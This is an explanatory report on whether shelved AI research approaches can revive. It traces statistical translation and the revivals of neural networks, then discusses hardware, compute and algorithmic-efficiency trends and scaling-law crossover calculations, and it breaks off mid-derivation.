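# Whether dormant AI research paths can revive through compute and algorithmic progress

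## What makes a research path dormant

In statistical machine translation, a computer program learns from existing text which sentence in one language most probably corresponds to a given sentence in another, without anyone writing grammar rules. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation proposed the idea in his memorandum *Translation* (1949), but researchers soon dropped it. About forty years later a group at IBM took it up again, and in the 2000s statistical systems became the standard kind of machine translation, until neural networks replaced them. Several other methods in artificial intelligence (AI) also looked hopeless for years and then worked. Faster computers explain some of these revivals, but others depended on something that computers could not provide.

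Weaver got the idea from wartime codebreaking. In a 1947 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, reproduced in History of Information's *Warren Weaver Suggests Applying Cryptanalysis Techniques to Translation*, he described looking at a Russian article as if it were English in an unfamiliar code. Wiener was not optimistic. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949) explained the reasoning to the public: codebreakers had found that letter frequencies and similar patterns hold to some degree in all languages.

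In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) at IBM said they believed the true obstacles to this approach had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, rather than the theoretical objections earlier researchers had raised. By 1990, computers were roughly 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament supplied about 100 million words of English with the matching French.

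Their program assumes that a French sentence T was translated from an English sentence S, and looks for the S that maximizes Pr(S) × Pr(T | S). Pr(S) is the plausibility of S as English, which the program estimates by counting which words follow which. Pr(T | S) is the probability that a translator given S would produce T, which it estimates from paired English and French sentences. In a test on 73 new sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, 5% of the outputs matched the official translation exactly and the group judged 48% reasonable.

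The diagnosis came from people arguing for a revival, and it leaves out the need for a suitable algorithm. The paired sentences do not show which French word goes with which English one. To work that out, Brown and colleagues used the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess, computes how probable each possible matching of words is, improves the guess accordingly and repeats. Statisticians had published it in the 1970s, and speech-recognition researchers had already used it. Even with a 1990 computer and the whole parliamentary record, Weaver would have needed this algorithm or something like it.

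### Dormant, refuted, returned

A dormant path is a research approach that most of its field has stopped pursuing because people judged it impractical, but that nobody has shown to be impossible. The second condition matters because better hardware cannot revive an approach that has been proven impossible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, gives an example in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), where he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm can do best on every possible task.

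In practice researchers blur the two. Weaver's critics raised theoretical objections that turned out not to be the real obstacle. Something similar happened with neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means showing it examples and changing those strengths, called weights or parameters, very slightly after each one to reduce its errors. Bengio recalls that many researchers thought this was hopeless for networks with many layers because training could get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although better settings exist elsewhere. His group later found that in a sufficiently large network most local minima are nearly as good as the best setting. The objection was a guess about how bad a typical local minimum would be, although it had sounded like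 mathematics.

A dormant path returns when it or a recognisable descendant becomes competitive on a task people care about. IBM's 1990 pilot reopened research on statistical translation, but by this standard the path returned only later, when statistical systems beat rule-based ones.

The return of an unchanged method is more informative than the return of a descendant. If the same algorithm fails in one decade and succeeds in another, the cause must be a change in its surroundings, such as the machines, data or tools. If a descendant succeeds, the cause may be its new parts. IBM's system was a descendant. It kept Weaver's decision to rely on statistics but dropped nearly everything else about the codebreaking analogy, which was only a sketch. A descendant should count as a return only if it keeps the feature that set the original apart from its rivals, because under a loose enough standard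 no idea in computing would ever count as dormant.

### Five binding constraints

A method can lack several things at once. Its binding constraint is the missing piece that would keep it from working even if it had everything else. Five kinds of binding constraint cover the cases relevant to this report.

- Compute: large neural networks took too long to train until graphics chips, designed for video games, gave what Bengio calls an immediate tenfold increase in speed.
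- A technical obstacle: networks with more than two or three layers often failed to train at all until researchers found a layer-by-layer procedure in 2006 and a better design for the units in 2011.
- Data: a statistical translator needs sentence pairs by the hundred thousand, and in 1949 there was hardly any text that a computer could read.
- A missing component: evolutionary search over computer programs needs a source of sensible changes to try, and random edits mostly break a program.
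- A missing idea: *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, anticipates a future kind of AI that would need very little compute to train, in which case what holds it up today is that nobody knows how to build it.

The last example is a conjecture, as its author says. It still shows why progress is hard to forecast when a path lacks an idea, because ideas don't follow a trend line the way chip prices do.

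Removing one constraint can also expose another. In Scientific American, Bengio credited the neural-network revival to training fixes, faster chips and large collections of labelled images, all within a few years. If any of these had been missing, the revival would probably have stalled. Calling one of them "the" constraint is therefore a claim about a particular date, and careful historians could disagree about it.

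### How fast compute has grown

Compute has the best records of the five. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to set a model's weights, regardless of how long training takes.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips, and rose from around 3×10⁴ to around 2×10¹⁴ FLOP. After 2010, it doubled about every 6 months. The pre-2010 trend is based on only 19 systems, but the change in growth rate is too large for that to matter much.

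More recent figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 that compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, whereas earlier designs read them one at a time. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, some 2.5 trillion times the level at which the pre-2010 trend ended. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an outsider's guess.

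Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49-fold, which multiply to roughly the fivefold total. Performance per dollar is the slower and older trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that it has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

A group working on a dormant path with a fixed budget benefits from the 1.49-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar, but not from the 3.5-fold yearly growth in spending. Over ten years at these rates, the same budget comes to buy about 54 times as much compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about ten-million-fold. Anyone who argues that a shelved method will soon be affordable "because compute grows fivefold a year" is therefore assuming that somebody will spend on it as companies now spend on transformers.

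### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute because the method has improved. If this year's method needs a quarter of the training compute that last year's needed for the same test score, researchers call this a fourfold compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The measured gain depends on the performance target, though. Early models can reach an easy target with extra compute alone, which makes better algorithms seem to matter less.

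Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The low estimate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which held the data and model size fixed. The high estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks how fast the minimum compute needed for a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches that level. The 60-fold figure is an average over several levels, weighted by the author's judgement.

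The other estimates fall in between. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, though he says it could easily change. He gives an 80% probability that the true figure is between two and fifty.

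Part of the trouble is that companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and tests stop being informative once models score near the top. But people also mean different things by progress. Ho points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two are not that different as algorithms. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and credits changes to the core learning algorithm, leaving aside the transformer itself, with a total efficiency gain of less than tenfold since 2018, about 30% a year. Its author says they have no experience training such models.

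The best experimental evidence supports this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the known improvements from small models and measured the effect. At that scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, and most of the remainder seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with compute. "Several times a year" is a fair summary of efficiency gains in the leading models, but it doesn't imply a stream of new algorithms.

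### Who gets the gains

Cheaper computing helps every method that can use the chips. Neural networks benefited from graphics processors that engineers had designed for video games. Algorithmic improvements are harder to transfer, because researchers find them while working on one method and usually fit them to it. Rotary position encodings, for instance, represent word order inside a transformer's comparison of words, so they are no use to a method that makes no such comparison. In its summary of the AlexNet result, which *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes, OpenAI limited its claim that algorithms had outpaced hardware to "AI tasks with high levels of recent investment".

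In Tadepalli's figures, research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grew about 2.5-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with roughly one doubling of efficiency, though the uncertainty is wide (0.45 to 2.5 doublings). Nobody has measured this ratio for a neglected method, but if efficiency follows effort there too, a path that nobody works on would improve little.

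If a dormant method and a fashionable one have equal, fixed budgets, cheaper hardware gives each about 54 times as much compute after ten years. The fashionable method also benefits from algorithmic progress, by about 110-fold at Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year and nearly 10,000-fold at Tadepalli's 2.5. The dormant method therefore becomes far cheaper to run but falls further behind. Lower cost alone does not revive it. It must also gain more from each unit of compute than its rival does, do something the rival cannot, or attract people who will improve it.

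The asymmetry has exceptions in both directions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that changes to graphics chips since 2019 have presumably made them better suited to transformers, so a method with a different pattern of calculation gains less than the headline 1.49. The same essay guesses that careful engineering can make a slapdash first implementation perhaps 20 times faster before reaching a limit. Dormant methods usually exist only in slapdash form, so a competent team could quickly remove some of their deficit.

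Algorithmic gains do sometimes spread. If Ho is right that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data, any method that learns from text can use that data too. Techniques also move between neighbouring fields. Brown and colleagues got the EM algorithm, their search procedure and their way of scoring English sentences through speech recognition. Speech researchers had kept improving statistical methods during years when hardly anyone in translation was willing to use them.

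## Hardware and the return of neural networks

Neural networks have been dormant twice. Researchers gave up on them in the 1960s, took them up again in the 1980s, mostly dropped them in the 1990s, and returned to them for good after an image-recognition contest in 2012. Their revival required data, some technical fixes, and a particular kind of computer that engineers had developed for other reasons. This history therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that an old idea only needs a faster computer.

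### Two declines

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, which were among the earliest networks that learned from examples. A perceptron has a single layer of adjustable weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what such machines can compute.

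The simplest function the unit cannot compute is "exclusive or", which requires it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

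This argument applies only to single-layer networks and did not refute neural networks in general, since a network with two layers can compute exclusive or. But according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, nobody in the 1960s knew how to train the extra layers efficiently, because changing a weight in the middle of a network could have complicated effects on the output.

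*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) dates the first decline of neural networks to about 1965, four years before the book by Minsky and Papert that often gets the blame. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic, and Bernard Widrow's group turned to using single units as signal filters. Rosenblatt's group ran out of money, and he died in 1971. Minsky, who had built a network of 40 neurons in 1951, already had doubts before the decline, partly about cost. In a 1981 magazine profile that Liu quotes, he recalled deciding that large random networks were either a bad idea or would need "thousands or millions of neurons", which he could not afford.

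Backpropagation supplied the missing training method. The program compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates, for each weight in the last layer, whether raising it would reduce or increase the error. The chain rule of calculus then gives the same information for each earlier layer in turn. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the method's invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, although the paper that popularized it, by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, appeared in 1986. If the 1963 date is right, the method existed before the first decline of neural networks, but the people who needed it apparently didn't know about it.

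Image recognition also needed the convolutional network, which examines a picture through small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights that slides across the whole image, so a filter that responds to vertical edges works anywhere in the picture. Because the network reuses each filter, it needs far fewer weights than if every unit had its own connection to every pixel. Hooker credits the deep convolutional design to Fukushima and Miyake in 1982 and its combination with backpropagation to Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1989.

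By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques. At one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a history quoted by Understanding AI. But they did badly on larger and more complicated images, and neural networks went into a second decline. Liu dates this decline to between 1990 and 2010 and describes it as undramatic, unlike the first. Many researchers moved to methods with tidier mathematics, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

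The 2012 ImageNet contest ended the second decline. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. A convolutional network from the University of Toronto, now called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In a new preface to the reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that at about that time a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

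AlexNet was similar to LeCun's earlier designs. His 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Nearly the same method had failed on complicated images in an earlier decade, so the explanation for AlexNet's success must lie mostly in changes outside the method itself.

### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

Running a neural network is mostly multiplying and adding. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a program can do this for the whole layer at once by multiplying a table of weights, called a matrix, by a matrix of inputs. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so the entries can all be computed at the same time.

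The main chip of an ordinary computer, the central processing unit (CPU), makes little use of that independence. It can follow any sequence of instructions, but it works through them largely one after another, and its data arrive from memory through a single channel, a limit known as the von Neumann bottleneck. One layer of AlexNet, for example, joins 4,096 units to 4,096 others and so has about 16.8 million weights. To process one image, the chip must fetch every weight from memory and use it for just one multiplication and one addition. Processing a hundred images together lets the chip use each weight a hundred times per fetch, but it must then do a hundred times as much arithmetic.

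Hooker argues that this made it impossible to train networks with many layers on CPUs. That is slightly too strong, since Google trained one on 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, though hardly anyone else could have afforded to.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds of small units that carry out the same simple instruction on different data. Engineers designed it that way for video games, which must calculate the colours of many pixels many times a second. These calculations are largely independent of one another, as are those for the entries of a matrix product. Researchers tried neural networks on GPUs as early as 2004, and from 2006 Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, offered CUDA, a platform for programming its chips to do other kinds of calculation. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in five to six days. Understanding AI puts the gain over a CPU at "hundreds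 of times". At that rate, the same training run would have taken at least a year and a half on one CPU.

GPU memory limited network size. Each of the two cards Krizhevsky and colleagues used had 3 gigabytes, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

### Cheaper chips and different chips

Hooker's comparison of two experiments is the standard illustration of what GPUs changed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in unlabelled video images. Hooker writes that another group solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), the paper on the later experiment, describes a somewhat larger machine made up of three servers, each with two four-core CPUs and four GPUs, for a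 total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The GPU system was still far cheaper than Google's equipment, according to The Register (2013), which relied on a report in Wired and priced them at about $20,000 and $1 million respectively.

A drop like that comes from both the steady fall in the price of computing and gamers buying a chip with a layout that suited neural networks. Anyone planning neural-network research in 1990 could have counted on only the first.

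Hooker puts the improvement in microprocessors between 1980 and 2010 at three orders of magnitude, or about tenfold per decade. At that rate, the tenfold speedup that Yoshua Bengio estimates for GPUs equals about ten years of ordinary progress, and the fiftyfold price difference in the cat experiment equals about 17 years. Training compute doubled every 20 months before 2010, and at that faster rate the two gains equal between five and ten years. By this rough calculation, neural networks would probably have come back even without a market for video games, some time between the late 2010s and about 2030.

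Neural network hardware with a suitable design still failed when it was too expensive to improve. Engineers built specialised hardware in the late 1980s and 1990s, including an analogue chip in 1991, but none of it lasted. Hooker blames the cost of making custom chips and the lack of a consumer market to cover it. Games brought GPUs millions of customers, which made them both suitable and cheap, so historians find it hard to separate the effects of design and price.

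Retellings of the Coates experiment usually leave out that the group redesigned its network to suit the chip. In the original design, each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, so the weight table was mostly zeros. The group's first GPU program for this design ran at 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. The group reached roughly 800 billion by arranging the units in blocks that shared the same patch, which broke the calculation into ordinary full matrix multiplications.

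### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls this influence the hardware lottery. An idea can win or lose because of how well it suits the available hardware and software, rather than how good it is compared with the alternatives. She attributes the long wait mostly to economics. While general-purpose chips kept improving on schedule, a specialised design made little commercial sense because the next ordinary CPU would soon overtake it. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over which chips were built and learned to treat hardware as fixed.

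Software also matters in her account. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly wrote in LISP and Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules and therefore to symbolic AI. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and most people who built them used lower-level languages such as C++. Matlab offered a convenient tool from 1992, and dedicated software such as Torch followed in the 2000s. In an interview that Liu quotes, Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, recalled that when he was a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s, he and his friends had to write their network from scratch. On its first real problem it ran overnight without settling on an answer, then for another day, and they went back to symbolic methods.

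The software half of the argument is weaker than the hardware half because it may reverse cause and effect. John McCarthy created LISP for AI research when he and his colleagues already favoured symbolic methods. The language probably helped keep those methods popular, but their popularity also explains why it was created. Similarly, Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Google and Facebook developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, which automate backpropagation, as deep learning became popular. These tools then made it easier for others to take up deep learning.

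Hooker calls the usefulness of GPUs for neural networks a fluke, but how much luck was involved is debatable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not have neural networks in mind, but he had spent billions of dollars making the company's chips usable for scientific computing in general. Investors disliked the spending, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, Google DeepMind researchers writing for the computer-architecture group SIGARCH, think today's chip makers should do as Huang did, keeping a specialised chip that already sells well and making it more general.

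### Leaving the mainstream since 2020

The more consequential part of Hooker's essay forecasts that specialized chips will make it harder to pursue methods outside the mainstream. Companies had begun making chips specifically for neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing units, which devote most of their circuitry to matrix multiplication. She argued that an unusual method would now have to outperform rivals that run on hardware designed for them. Her main evidence was capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran tolerably on CPUs but very slowly on the new accelerators.

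Six years later, the mainstream is narrow. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* summarises a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only transformers among the ten best models on every major benchmark. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts mentions of chips in research papers and finds Nvidia still far ahead, although mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year. Air Street invests in AI companies, but a count of mentions leaves little room for promotional bias.

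None of this proves that better ideas are losing, because the leaderboards would look the same if transformers were simply the best method available. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg raise, but don't fully accept, the possibility that deep learning won fairly by improving whenever people gave it more compute, and that a common type of chip now lets everyone compete on equal terms. *The Giant Hippocampus* (July 2026) takes a middle position that seems right. It holds that the lottery neither discredits the transformer nor proves its rivals superior, and that it mainly affected which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to develop.

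A method that is better in principle and loses only because of the chips would settle the matter. Candidates exist, but the evidence for them is thin. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in repeated passes instead of writing it word by word, but only as a possibility. In *The Hardware Friction Map*, the independent blogger lambpetros claims that between 2023 and 2025 hardware costs were a better predictor than small-scale tests of which new designs companies adopted. Hooker's account implies the same, but the claim is one person's reading of recent releases.

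Sparse networks, in which most weights are zero or inactive at any moment, offer a better test because Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips or specialised software would probably remove the bias against them. At the end of 2025, the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) still listed robust support for sparse and changing models among the open challenges. One form of sparsity did succeed, the "mixture of experts", in which each fragment of text activates only part of the network. According to Dubach, over 60% of the leading models released in 2025 use it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Each active part is still an ordinary matrix multiplication, so this design, like Coates's blocks, departed from the mainstream in a form the chips could handle.

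The software barrier may be falling faster. GPUs run short programs called kernels, and unusual methods need new ones. Only specialists can write these well. *KernelBand* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to write kernels. On 23 hard kernels, it produced correct code 67.1% of the time, compared with 38.6% for an earlier system. *KernelFoundry* (2026) tested whether automatic tuning adapts kernels to a specific chip, using two Intel GPUs. On the GPU they were tuned for, 70% of kernels ran faster than versions tuned for the other, with average speedups of 1.54-fold on one GPU and 1.11-fold on the other.

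Hooker had proposed automatic tuning as a remedy in 2020. It would help a small group with an unfashionable method more than a large company that already employs specialists, but no kernel can add circuits that a chip lacks. Arithmetic is also no longer the main shortage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the limits as software and the "memory wall", the slow movement of data between memory and processor. Earlier machines, which multiplied far more slowly, had the same problem, known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

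*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that algorithms always adapt to the available hardware, whether or not anyone intends it, so engineers should design the two together, starting from the physics, rather than leave the match to chance. The drawback for a dormant path is that somebody must pay for a chip before anyone knows whether the method works.

### Was it just compute?

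The case that AlexNet needed only compute is stronger than critics usually allow. AlexNet's main parts were more than twenty years old. In 2021, Norvig listed the improvements in data and algorithms but still thought computing power had probably made the biggest difference. The paper's measurements also support this view. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that a new way of normalising the signals between layers cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points and a change in how the network condenses its filter outputs cut it by 0.3, a total of 1.5 points compared with a winning margin of 10.9. They also wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if people simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

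Large sets of labelled images were difficult to build. In 2007, when Fei-Fei Li began assembling ImageNet, an earlier collection of hers had about 9,000 images, and few people in her field thought more images would help. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She had planned to hire students to check the images, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. When the 14 million labelled images were ready in 2009, the main computer-vision conference presented the work in a poster session.

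AlexNet trained on the contest's share of this collection, about 1.2 million images, and would have benefited from more. Choosing among 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters. With so little label information per parameter, a network tends to memorise its examples instead of learning what they have in common, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this by also training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Without these copies, they say, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that no unit can rely too heavily on another. Training on a GPU with only Li's earlier collection would not have produced AlexNet.

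The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 also show what the data achieved without neural networks. Support vector machines won both, but the second winner barely improved on the first, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. Coates and colleagues provide evidence on compute without better methods or labels. After repeating Google's result with a network of 1.8 billion parameters, they trained one with 11 billion on the same unlabelled images, and it did slightly worse. Its best unit for recognising cats was right 69.4% of the time, against 73.0% in the smaller network and 64.7% for guessing. Substantial tuning improved the larger network's scores only slightly, and the group thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. One experiment doesn't prove that greater size was useless, but researchers could not yet rely on size alone.

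Technical fixes are the hardest of the three to weigh. Backpropagation calculates the correction for an early layer by multiplying one factor for each layer above it. Each factor includes the slope of the function that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. For the S-shaped logistic function, a common early choice, the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ten such slopes multiply to at most about one millionth, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. The layer-by-layer training of 2006 was one remedy. Another was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active.

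In a small test that Krizhevsky and colleagues ran on a four-layer network, rectified units reached a set error level six times faster than S-shaped ones. If the same factor held for AlexNet, S-shaped units would have stretched its training from five and a half days to about a month. A few more years of faster chips would have made up for that delay, so at AlexNet's depth compute could partly have substituted for rectified units. It could not have done so in a network with dozens of layers, because the product of the S-shaped units' small slopes shrinks exponentially with depth, and chips don't improve fast enough to compensate.

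Dotan and Milli raise a different objection. They argue that the ImageNet contest was itself part of the cause, because it persuaded the field to judge methods where data and compute are plentiful, which favours deep learning. When data are scarce, support vector machines and several other methods often do better than deep networks. Dotan and Milli are right that the field chose these conditions and that the choice had drawbacks. But reading cheques and recognising objects in photographs were useful tasks before anyone organised contests around them, and deep networks did become better at them.

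### Chips or papers for the researchers of 2008

People who disagree about the causes sometimes ask whether a large supply of modern chips or a stack of modern papers would have helped the AI researchers of 2008 more.

Those who credit hardware say that modern deep learning began when people applied old methods with more compute, and they challenge the other side to name an important AI method that has worked without a lot of it. They argue that with fast enough machines, researchers in 2008 could have tried thousands of variations and found the necessary tricks. Norvig's experience with his failed network is consistent with this view. He thought that with modern computing power it would have settled on an answer in about five seconds.

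Those who think the papers mattered more than the chips argue that waiting for training runs is a small part of research. Most of the time goes into deciding what to try, writing the code and understanding the results, and faster chips don't speed up that work much. They think earlier researchers with today's chips would still have needed many years to arrive at something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, without instructions for building it. They also think that, with those instructions, the researchers could have wired together the GPUs they already had or ordered custom chips, and had a small version running within a year or so.

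A calculation makes the second position more plausible than it might seem. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3. If performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, the same computation would have cost about 120 times as much in 2008, or $1.4 billion, which no laboratory would have spent on an untested idea. But papers from 2026 would also contain six more years of algorithmic progress, which would reduce the cost to about $85 million at 1.6-fold a year, or about $6 million at 2.5-fold. These figures are probably too low, because some of the measured progress comes from better data and some newer techniques depend on features that 2008 chips lacked. Still, a large company could have afforded the lower half of that range.

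The history from 2006 to 2012 partly supports both sides. Suitable chips were on sale throughout, but most researchers ignored them, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. This supports the view that the papers mattered more, since the hardware did little until somebody knew how to use it. The evidence for hardware is that Hinton's group tried CUDA on speech recognition in 2009, was surprised by how well it worked, and won the ImageNet contest three years later with mostly old methods. Neither the hardware nor the papers would have been enough to produce AlexNet in 2008, because Li's team was still labelling the pictures.

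## Methods that lose in small tests and win in large ones

Researchers usually try a new method on a small scale, because large experiments are expensive, and drop it if it does worse than the standard one. This is sensible when the ranking stays the same at every scale, but it can lead them to drop a method that gains more from each extra unit of compute. Such a method can trail in every test its supporters can afford and still be the better choice for anyone with a larger budget. A lack of compute is then what holds it back, and it can return without being changed. The arithmetic is simple, but clear examples are harder to find than one might expect.

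### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 is about equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text can't be predicted exactly. Researchers call that minimum the irreducible loss and the rest of a model's loss the reducible loss.

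A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. Its simplest form is

reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

where C is the training compute in FLOP, a is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and α is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. With an exponent of 0.08, ten times the compute lowers it by 17%, and halving it takes only about 5,800 times the compute. Small differences in the exponent therefore matter a great deal.

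Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such laws to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exponent for compute was about 0.05. Their fits assumed that the loss could fall to zero. Later studies subtract an irreducible minimum from the loss, which is one reason they report larger exponents.

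In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed formula, known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. It separates the two things that training compute pays for, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the compute exponent at the best split as the product of the parameter and data exponents divided by their sum, which here is 0.154. Doubling the parameter exponent from 0.34 to 0.68 would raise the compute exponent only to 0.198. A dormant method that uses its parameters much more efficiently than its rivals but needs as much text would therefore get only part of the benefit.

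### Where two curves cross

Suppose an established method A and a dormant method B follow scaling laws with exponents α and β and the same irreducible loss. They draw level when a_A · C^(−α) = a_B · C^(−β). Multiplying both sides by C^β and dividing by a_A gives C^(β−α) = a_B/a_A, so the crossover is at

C* = (a_B/a_A)^(1/(β−α))

B starts behind and later overtakes A only if it has both the larger constant and the larger exponent.

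In an invented example, A's reducible loss is 20 · C^(−0.05) and B's is 80 · C^(−0.08). At 10^16 FLOP, A's loss is 3.17 and B's is 4.20, about 32% higher. Most people would stop testing B at that point. But the curves cross near 10^20 FLOP, and at 10^24 FLOP B's loss is about 24% lower than A's.

The difficulty is that the crossover depends strongly on the difference between the exponents. The table leaves both losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged and varies only that difference. The last column assumes one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

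| Difference between exponents | Crossover | Time for one run at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 10^20 FLOP | 10 hours |
| 0.02 | about 10^22 FLOP | 7 weeks |
| 0.01 | about 10^28 FLOP | 160,000 years |

With a difference of 0.03, a determined student could find the crossover in a weekend, but with 0.01, reaching it would take more than twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. All three cases look identical at 10^16 FLOP. Even after tests at 10^17 and 10^18, B's loss would differ by less than 5% between the last two cases, and careless tuning can easily produce an error of that size. Any forecast of when a trailing method will overtake is subject to this uncertainty.

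The example also shows why nobody can describe the advantage of such a method with one number. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C): the new method, trained with C/f(C), does as well as the old one trained with C. For two power laws with a common floor, this works out as

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1−α/β)

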